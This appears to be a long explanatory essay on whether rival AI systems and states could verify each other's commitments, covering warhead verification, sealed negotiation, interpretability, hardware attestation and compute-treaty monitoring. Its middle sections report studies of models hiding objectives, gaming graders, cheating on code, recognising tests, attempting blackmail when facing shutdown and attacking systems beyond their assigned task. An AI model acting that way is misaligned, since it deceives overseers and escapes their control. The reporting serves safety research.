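The same researchers published a design for warheads in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, then built a simple version. It uses detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with. An inspection would go roughly like this:

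1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, perhaps one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile. They also agree on a total number of bubbles, say 1,200 in each detector.
2. The owner secretly prepares a set of detectors for each object. If neutrons passing through the reference warhead would add 700 bubbles to a particular detector, the owner puts 500 there in advance.
3. The inspector chooses the angle and the energy of the neutron beam, and decides at random which set of detectors to use with which object.
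4. The owner fires the neutrons through each object, and both sides check that the beam has the agreed strength.
5. They count the bubbles. An object that matches the reference warhead gives about 1,200 in every detector.

The inspector knew before the test that a matching object would give a count of 1,200, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from that result. Even the random variation is the same as it would be with no object in the way. But if a fake lets through enough neutrons to add 800 bubbles, the total is 1,300. Random variation in a count of 1,200 is typically about 35, so an excess of 100 would give the inspector reason to be suspicious.

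The owner could try to hide this by preparing a set with only 400 bubbles for the fake, but the inspector decides where each set goes. With one fake and one reference warhead, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will swap the sets and get counts of 1,300 and 1,100. If every swap exposed the fake, a cheat would get through five such rounds about 3% of the time. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

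Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal cover. They used seven detectors, one angle and one neutron energy, and repeated each test ten times. When the pattern matched the reference, the counts varied around the agreed total just as expected from chance. The test clearly detected three fakes: one with the pattern reversed, one with a steel cube added and one with a steel cube removed. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time. The researchers recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for such cases.

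The method hides the design as long as the test succeeds, but the inspector still has to trust the reference warhead. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, points out that identical empty containers could also produce identical results. The inspector needs some other reason to believe the reference is genuine, and has to make sure nobody replaces it between inspections.

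A failed test also poses a risk to the owner, because the counts reveal part of the pattern that the owner prepared. Philippe and colleagues see this as a useful deterrent, since an owner who cheats risks revealing real secrets. But an honest owner could also reveal secrets by accident. Marleau and colleagues warn that a slightly misaligned object would leave visible edges in the results, and that if the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the entire prepared pattern.

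No arms treaty has used the method. The American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported little progress after the *Nature* paper and little need for it, since no treaty was waiting for such a system. A later design can distinguish between isotopes, or forms, of the same element, which the simple cube test did not attempt. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still describes how best to verify warheads as an unsolved problem.

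Computer programs may be better suited to such proofs than warheads are. Marleau and colleagues note that a digital zero-knowledge proof can confirm the result of any computation, and that repeating a digital test takes little effort compared with repeating a neutron measurement. A could in principle prove that its program outputs "keep" when it reads B's program, without showing B the code. However, in 2015 Marleau and colleagues estimated that proving even some short calculations could take hours or days. B would also face a problem similar to the one with the reference warhead, because a proof about one program doesn't help if A acts on the output of another.

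### Negotiating in a sealed box

Two AI agents might need to discuss much more than a single yes-or-no fact. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent could put a copy of itself into a secure computing environment, or box. The copies could read each other's full code but could not act outside the box. The copies would work out what each agent's commitments require and report only the agreed actions and any information both sides had agreed to release. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

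The box is a security device and makes no decisions about the bargain. The agents outside never see each other's code, and if the talks fail, they don't have to learn why.

Each agent could write and send a smaller negotiating program that the other side's program can easily analyse, rather than a complete copy of itself. Even a principal whose mind can't be read, such as a human, could send one. The box would then release only the terms of a deal or a notice that there is no deal.

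Repeated verdicts can reveal secrets. Suppose two parties, A and B, are dividing $100, and A wants to know the smallest share B would accept. If A can send negotiators with different demands one after another and see whether each gets a deal, it can find B's limit to the nearest dollar in seven tries by halving the range each time. To prevent this, the parties would have to limit the number of attempts or make every verdict binding.

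Secrecy also does not stop parties from exaggerating. Suppose A and B are splitting $100. A would accept $30 and B would accept $40, and the box gives each side its stated minimum plus half of what remains. If both are truthful, A gets $45 and B gets $55. If A claims to need $50, it gets $55 and B gets $45. But if B also exaggerates and claims to need $60, their demands add up to $110 and there is no deal.

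Full copies might solve this, because each copy could read the other's real limit in its code. But A could send an altered copy that believes A needs $50. B's copy would find no sign of dishonesty, because the altered copy would not be lying. So the method works only if each side can check that the copy in the box has the same goals and information as the agent outside.

The parties also have to trust the box. They could use attested hardware, which signs a statement about what software it has loaded, but they would then depend on whoever made the hardware. DiGiovanni and Clifton also mention secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods for calculating a joint result from several parties' secrets without revealing them. For example, three colleagues could use it to find out who earns the most without telling each other their salaries.

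No known treaty or truce between rivals relies on a sealed negotiation of this kind. Even a perfect box could only produce a verdict, which somebody would still have to carry out. Parties dividing money could deposit it beforehand with a program that pays it out according to the verdict, but they could not hand over an army or a valley this way, so each would still need a reason to expect the other to honour the result.

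## Can anyone read what a trained AI system will do?

In a sealed box, each side's copy is supposed to find the other's real limits by reading its code. This is easy for a program of a few lines, but nobody yet knows how to do it reliably for a language model, the kind of neural network behind most of today's AI agents.

The copy-matching program's rule for keeping the bargain is written in a line or two of code, which anyone who knows the programming language can find. A language model has no such line, and what it does depends mostly on its weights. Llama 3.3, a mid-sized model from the American company Meta, has 70 billion of them. Reading them at one a second would take more than 2,200 years and still would not show what the model does, because each weight has its effect only in combination with the others.

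Leskelä compares trained AI systems to animal brains. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still cannot fully explain what it does, and nobody could predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain. The comparison makes AI systems seem a little harder to read than they are, because the worm's map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly. A model's weights are those strengths, so anyone who has them can run the model and see what it does with any input.

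But that answers the question only for that input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model might keep its bargain after every message an inspector tries but break it after one the inspector did not think of.

### Why no checker works for every program

Predicting what ordinary code will do also has limits. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a yes-or-no question about what a program does has different answers for different programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

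Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever answer "break". For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X, ignores the result, and then answers "break". The new program answers "break" exactly when X finishes, so we could use the checker on it to determine whether X ever finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

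Programs can sometimes verify each other despite Rice's theorem. A checker can be right about many programs and answer "don't know" about the rest. DUPOC does roughly this when it breaks the bargain with any program it cannot prove things about. Programmers can also write a program so that the proof is easy, and rivals who want a bargain have a reason to do so. The theorem does not apply to a network that reads a limited amount of text and gives one answer, because such a network always finishes. An inspector could in principle try every input, but 10⁹⁴ messages are too many to try in practice.

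Studying the weights directly may not help either. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no feasible inspection could find.

### Letting the model write a program

A trained system could avoid some of this difficulty by sending a short program to act for it, like the small negotiating programs for the sealed box. The rival would then have to understand that program. In a 2013 tournament, people submitted programs that received each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

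Language models are better at predicting what a program will do from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave a range of models 239 programs that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

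An inspector that misreads about one program in eight might be good enough for the valley's Prisoner's Dilemma, but not for a bargain where a successful cheat would gain far more. The task was also fairly easy, because the opponent was always the same and the programs' authors were not trying to mislead anyone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs that played against each other. The programs played ten matches of ten rounds each, and between matches the agents could read each other's code and write new programs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

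The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although they and the plain payoff-maximisers took moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. Only the deceptive agents often used feints, programs that another language model, GPT-4o, judged to be designed mainly to mislead a reader. In a simulation where the more successful kinds of agent spread, populations of either cooperative or deceptive agents were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

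The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match. After that they relied mainly on how the opponent had played, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma many settled on variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat works because the players meet again, even if neither reads the other's code, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner provide only weak evidence about bargains that rivals make once.

A short program also binds a system only in the situations it covers. Rivals dividing up the long-term future would face many situations nobody had foreseen, and would have to leave those to the trained systems.

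### What a chain of thought reveals

Most newer language models write out some reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the easiest part of a model's work to read because it is in ordinary language, but it often leaves out what produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

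Newer evidence comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that OpenAI published with its most capable public model. Researchers gave Astra a task, then asked a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding problem. The monitor saw only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions, or both. The researchers then compared the monitor's answers with what had happened.

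Astra's chain of thought was less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. When Astra wrote more, the gap narrowed but did not close everywhere. On one set of health questions, information the researchers had added shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave seemingly independent reasons for them. Monitors given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those given everything generally did worse.

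OpenAI also tested how well each model could control its chain of thought, with instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window in its chain of thought, and still answered correctly.

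OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, so a plan too complicated to work out silently should still leave traces. But Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing anything down. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described in the system card, suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may be about ten times as long as before. Choosing between "keep" and "break" might take very little written reasoning.

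### Looking inside the network

An inspector with access to the weights can also examine the numbers that pass through the network while it works. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method called the Jacobian lens, which turns some of these numbers into words. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer ℓ it holds a long list of numbers, h_ℓ. From the last list, h_final, it picks its next word. For each layer, the researchers calculate

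J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

J_ℓ measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would affect the final list, at the same point in the text or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying the current h_ℓ by J_ℓ and converting the result into words as the model does gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output, whether or not it ever outputs them.

These words affect the model's answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the lens, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Neel Nanda, who leads a similar research team at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on another model.

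Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to please the automatic graders used in training, exploit their biases and conceal this. Even when the question was simple arithmetic, such as 17 times 23, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words as the model began to answer. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method for reading the same layers found neither word.

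The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew what the model was hiding and could check for the right two words. The patterns the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity and cover only concepts that correspond to a single token. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad habit might not pass through them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors that did not know what to look for. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being loyal to a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model at length and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right.

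The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which had another model write many openings of texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the network. Tools that did look inside raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models and barely helped on others. Audits were hardest when a model had learned its behaviour from examples and had been through the stronger training against confessing. Sometimes a tool found good evidence, but the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

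A stronger investigator or the newer lens might do better, but even a 58% success rate can be useful, depending on the stakes. Suppose one of the valley communities thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's system has a hidden plan to break the agreement. It runs an audit that would find such a plan 58% of the time and never raises false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the community's estimate falls to about 15%. It is then about 85% sure of its rival, just above the 83% threshold for keeping its promise in the stag hunt. If the audit worked only 35.5% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 22%, and the community would still break its promise.

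### When a system recognises a test

An inspector can also ignore the network's insides, put the system in a tempting situation and watch what it does. But as with simulated programs, the system may be able to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work, with Astra or Sol taking over at the last step. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so part of the improvement might have come from Astra behaving better because it recognised the test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could not exclude cases where a model recognised the test without mentioning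 it in its reasoning.

Awareness of being tested was far more common in more artificial tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the first setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

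Gurnee and colleagues went further and removed the model's awareness that it was being tested. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and in 71% of runs the model stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

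The researchers then suppressed the patterns for these and similar words. The model identified the test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%. In most of the other runs it still refused on principle, so recognising the test was not the only reason it behaved well. But an inspector who relied on the original result would have estimated the risk at close to zero.

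Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, UK AISI saw Astra attack systems outside its assigned task, and noted that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the exercises are weaker evidence of what it would do to real systems.

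### From present thoughts to future conduct

A promise is about what a system will do later, so even a perfect reading of what it is doing now would not establish that it will keep the promise. In Fearon's example of preventive war, even if B could read A's thoughts this year and saw that A's promise was sincere, B would still have to worry about next year. Leskelä notes that being able to interpret an agent's decisions does not mean being able to predict them in a particular bargaining situation.

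Two of the models that Gurnee and colleagues examined illustrate the difference. The one with the hidden objective showed signs of it everywhere, even in arithmetic, so an inspector who tried only arithmetic would have caught it. The other had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and later safety training had made it behave well in conversation but not fully in its coding work. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests but no sign of the problem on requests unrelated to code, so an inspector who tried only conversation would have passed this model.

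Small changes in circumstances can greatly change how an AI system behaves. In the UK AISI exercises, Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A rival who had tested only the second version would have underestimated the rate of attacks in the first about thirtyfold.

With a copy of the weights, the rival could at least test the system in many scenarios, including ones in which the other side has grown weak or has stopped watching. Human negotiators could never do this. Nobody could test in advance what Ferdinand II would do after ten years of victories, for example. But the scenarios would have to pass for real, and the rival would have to think of the right ones. A system that keeps learning or builds up memories as it works may also respond differently next year from the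 copy its rival tested.

### Will later systems be easier to read?

The main reason to expect AI systems to become easier to understand is that they could benefit from it. Leskelä suggests that early systems might be poor at making believable promises, and that later ones might redesign themselves to be transparent to make bargains they otherwise couldn't. Systems that understand intelligence better than human researchers do might also find simpler designs that work just as well. Some researchers argue that many different models can do any given task about equally well, so at least a few of them are probably understandable. Leskelä doubts that this holds for general intelligence under competition.

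Redesign may not be necessary. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude kept its silent reasoning in patterns that correspond to words, though nobody built it to do so. The companies also have their own reasons to want readable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls keeping the chain of thought monitorable "a core goal", and the system card includes a promise not to accept further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that models are safe.

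Still, Astra became harder to read, although its makers wanted the opposite. The year before, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Forkast links the change to a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model does more of its work internally before writing anything. OpenAI has not found the cause of Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It is quite confident that architecture does not explain it, and fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish what the model wrote there. One generation of models is not much of a trend, but OpenAI may find it hard to prevent another decline if it cannot explain this one.

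Companies also want readable models mainly to supervise their own systems, and a model its maker can read may still be closed to a rival. Humans share an evolutionary history that helps them judge one another. AI systems from different developers would share much less, and Leskelä thinks they could be worse than people at recognising each other's honesty.

If it is possible to tell what a trained AI system will do, rival systems might jointly build a much more powerful one to examine them both and report whether each intends to keep its promises. Leskelä thinks this examiner would probably have to rely partly on each system's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour, much as a human judge of character does. It would also have to keep growing as the systems it examined became more capable, and the bargains it made possible would have to be worth more than the cost of running it.

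## Is the inspected program the one that is running?

An examiner that could read any AI system's intentions would be no use if a party gave it the wrong system. People quickly raise this objection to the idea that advanced AI systems could let rivals inspect copies of them. An inspector would need a way to tell whether its copy is genuine and which program will be running tomorrow. The game theory of programs that read each other assumes that both are known.

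Suppose B has inspected a program that A handed over, and is satisfied with it. B still has four questions:

- Is this really the code of A's system?
- Is A's machine executing it?
- Is A running something else on other machines?
- Will A leave it in place?

One bad answer is enough to make the inspection worthless.

### Rigged compilers

A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into instructions for the machine. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a rigged compiler could make honest source code misleading. When it translated the program that checks users' passwords, it would add a secret password that Thompson knew. When it translated a clean copy of the compiler's own source code, it would add both tricks to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the source code, and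 every later compiler built with the rigged one would still contain them.

A could use the same trick on its bargaining program. The source code would keep the bargain, but the compiler would add an instruction to break it. B would find nothing wrong in the source code, however carefully it read.

David A. Wheeler gave a full reply in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. B translates the source code of A's compiler with a compiler of its own. This produces a new compiler, which B uses to translate the same source code again. If A's compiler really came from that source code, the second result should match A's compiler bit for bit. B's own compiler can have flaws, as long as it lacks the trick hidden in A's, and a rival that writes its own tools can be fairly confident of that.

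A compiler doesn't produce the weights of a trained AI system, but B can read them directly from the file. If B also wants to know how A got them, it could repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this kind of check for treaties between states. It would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

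### A signed statement from the hardware

Having the right file doesn't show that A's machine is running it. Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it has loaded, is meant to provide that evidence. It relies on hashes, which are short numbers calculated from files. In practice, nobody can make a different file with the same hash. The hash of 70 billion weights fits on one line, and changing a single weight gives a completely different number.

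In outline, attestation works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with it.
2. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the chip calculates the hash of the next piece of software before running it. That piece does the same for the next, and so on up to the AI system and its weights.
3. B sends a new random number, so that A cannot reuse an old statement.
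4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. B checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program it inspected.

If all of this works, B knows that a machine with a genuine key loaded the program B inspected. Sensitivity to any change makes the copy-matching program too fragile, but it is useful here because B wants to detect every change.

Commercial versions exist. The American AI chip maker NVIDIA runs a service that checks such statements, and Google's Titan security chip measures the built-in software of its AI servers, according to dotmagazine (2026). Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes the aim as convincing an outsider that a certain program is running on hardware whose operator cannot interfere with the program.

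That is a lot to ask when the operator is a rival state. If A were the United States and B were China, B would have to trust an American company's certificate for a machine under American control. People with physical access to the machines have defeated attestation on commercial hardware. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. They also discuss a related scheme in which chips report their own location. They say its main weakness is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

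### Altered chips

Somebody could also tamper with a chip before it leaves the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check chips from design to fabrication. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several.

The possible attacks include a flaw hidden in a circuit design bought from another firm, a change to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and a substitute chip inside the original package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points out that an update cannot repair such changes once the chip is in use.

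B could take some of A's chips apart. Suppose A supplies 100 chips, ten of them altered, and B dismantles 20 at random. If dismantling always exposes an alteration, B has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If A needs only one altered chip, B's chance falls to 20%. B also has to recognise the alteration when it sees it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its design files among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

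Few rivals could avoid this by making their own chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Having so few suppliers makes chips easier to count, but it also leaves rivals dependent on the same companies.

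### Recording what goes in and out

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to check a data centre without any processor that both sides have to trust. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world would pass through a device that records a hash of each message. B would receive only the hashes, while A kept the messages. B could later pick some of the hashes, and A would have to send the corresponding messages to a separate secure facility. Computers there would rerun the declared program and check that it gives the same answers. B would learn whether the answers matched, but not what the messages said.

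Each side would guard against the other's electronics with simple physics. A glass splitter would divide the light in the cable that carries the hashes to B, so A could see everything B received but could not interfere with it. Internet messages also contain some numbers that must be unpredictable, which a cheat could use to smuggle information out. The two sides would therefore generate these numbers together, by a procedure similar to tossing a coin, so that neither could choose them.

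B would not have to check every message. If A misreports a share p of its messages and B checks k of them at random, B's chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If A misreported one message in a thousand, B would have a 96% chance of catching A with 3,200 random checks. Random checks suit a limit on large amounts of computing better than a promise that a single message can break. If A's system sends a million messages, and one of them orders the seizure of B's granaries, 3,200 random checks would have only a 0.3% chance of including that message. B would have to insist on checking every message that could carry such an order, and would still find out only afterwards.

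The recordings would miss any signal that left the building by another route, such as a hidden transmitter, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that inspectors guarding the building will prevent this. Their device would stop A from getting the results of a secret program out of the data centre, but it would not directly stop A from running the program there. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

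*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* similarly describes checks that the parties could add to existing AI hardware, in principle with off-the-shelf parts. Inspectors would confirm that the devices were wired and installed correctly, but would not have to examine the silicon.

Even a correct record of a system's messages doesn't show what happens in the world. A's system could order A's soldiers to stay at home, as promised, and A's generals could ignore the order.

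### Copies on other machines

A could pass every check on one machine and run a different program on another. B is unlikely to find hidden copies of the program, because they are easy to store. Llama 3.3's weights, for example, take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a memory stick. But running a large AI system takes many specialised chips. If B knew where all of A's chips were and what each was doing, A could not run a secret system.

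Scher and Thiergart apply this idea to an agreement between the United States and China. The parties would declare their chips, inspectors would count them, and both sides would then track new chips from the factory. Each data centre would keep a register of its work, let the other side verify as much of it as possible, and show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one AI system across many sites.

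A draft treaty shows what this might involve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. They measure training in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. The main limits are:

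- Nobody may train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A large data centre is harder to check. Suppose one has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of their work in a 30-day month. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours, enough for about 6 × 10²³ operations. That is below the level that is banned outright but far above the level where monitoring is supposed to begin.

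The treaty would forbid training the systems that optimists expect to bargain with each other, but rivals who wanted such bargains would need many of the same checks. They would also need stricter ones, because running a system takes far less computing than training it. A single server with eight H100s has enough memory for four copies of Llama 3.3, so a hidden copy of a fairly capable agent could run below the treaty's limit. Though unable to do the work of a whole data centre, it could advise A on when best to break its promise.

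### How much computing could a state hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden chips will be the first part of such a treaty to become impossible. They cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

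Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

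These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be hard to conceal. They add that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

A state might even hide its chips on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s would be manageable, and that the warmed water would probably not reveal the site except in calm shallows. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have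 one about every half hour, and nobody could open the sealed containers to fix them. Building the site would also attract attention, since only about 60 ships lay submarine cables and other countries can track them. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised factories more likely hiding places.

Progress in AI makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a system of a given ability falls to a third each year. On that trend, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years, far too few for satellites to detect. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

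### Six kinds of evidence

Since no single check is reliable, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ones. The checks are meant for rules about thousands of AI chips running for months.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Record what each chip runs | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
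| **Sensors** | Compare power use and other measurements with the declared work | The analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Encourage and protect staff who report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| **Intelligence work** | Collect evidence through agents, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

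If each of the six layers missed half of all violations, independently of the others, all six together would miss one in 64. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three could provide some assurance with little preparation, though on the same assumption they would together miss one violation in eight.

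In practice they would probably do worse, because all three depend on somebody talking, being caught in a lie or leaving a trace. A small and loyal group might defeat them all. Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. If AI systems did most of the work, even fewer people would be in a position to defect.

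Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could agree to build AI systems that refuse to help violate treaties. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for 2024 systems, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. B would also have to confirm that A was running the version that refuses.

### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they describe need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, chips that could prove their location would have to measure how long signals take to reach servers around the world, and would need better protection against tampering. But inspectors with physical access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

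Access can also replace some of the technology for checking what chips do. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still send out text but could not efficiently train a large system together. Inspectors would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

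They also describe a more advanced device, a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. In 2026 Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures among the proposed solutions.

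Scher and colleagues therefore rely on inspectors with continuing physical access, at least at first. They argue that inspectors cannot verify how chips are used without knowing where they are, and that owners could refuse to install reporting software on their chips. If inspectors still could not tell what some chips were doing, they could have those chips switched off, and they could confirm that the power was off without understanding the neural network the chips had been running.

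Switching machines off can enforce a ban, but it cannot show that a running system will keep a bargain. Physical inspections of a rival's data centres also reintroduce the transparency–security trade-off.

### Will the program still be there tomorrow?

Attestation describes what a machine has loaded at one moment, and A could replace the program a minute later, so B needs repeated attestations or permanent monitoring. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that discovering a forbidden AI system only after somebody has trained and copied it "provides information, not a warning", so checks have to continue throughout training.

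How quickly B needs to know depends on how fast A could do damage. If A would need a month to prepare an attack, a daily check might be enough. If A's new program could empty a shared account in a second, even a check every minute would come too late.

The parties could instead make the program impossible to change unless both agree. Koopmanschap and Barten mention chips that run only with a valid licence. If each licence needed signatures from both A and B, the chips would work like Schelling's vault with two padlocks. But B could then shut down A's system by refusing to sign, so A would probably demand the same power over B's. And a licence would not stop A from switching to unlicensed machines that B had never found.

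### Building a new system together

Some people who take the true-copy objection seriously suggest that the rivals should not rely on inspecting existing systems at all. A's and B's systems would instead build a new one together and let it carry out the bargain:

1. The two systems negotiate a design for the new one, including how much weight it will give to each side's goals.
2. They build it from scratch in a neutral place, and each watches every step.
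3. Each side transfers its resources to the new system.
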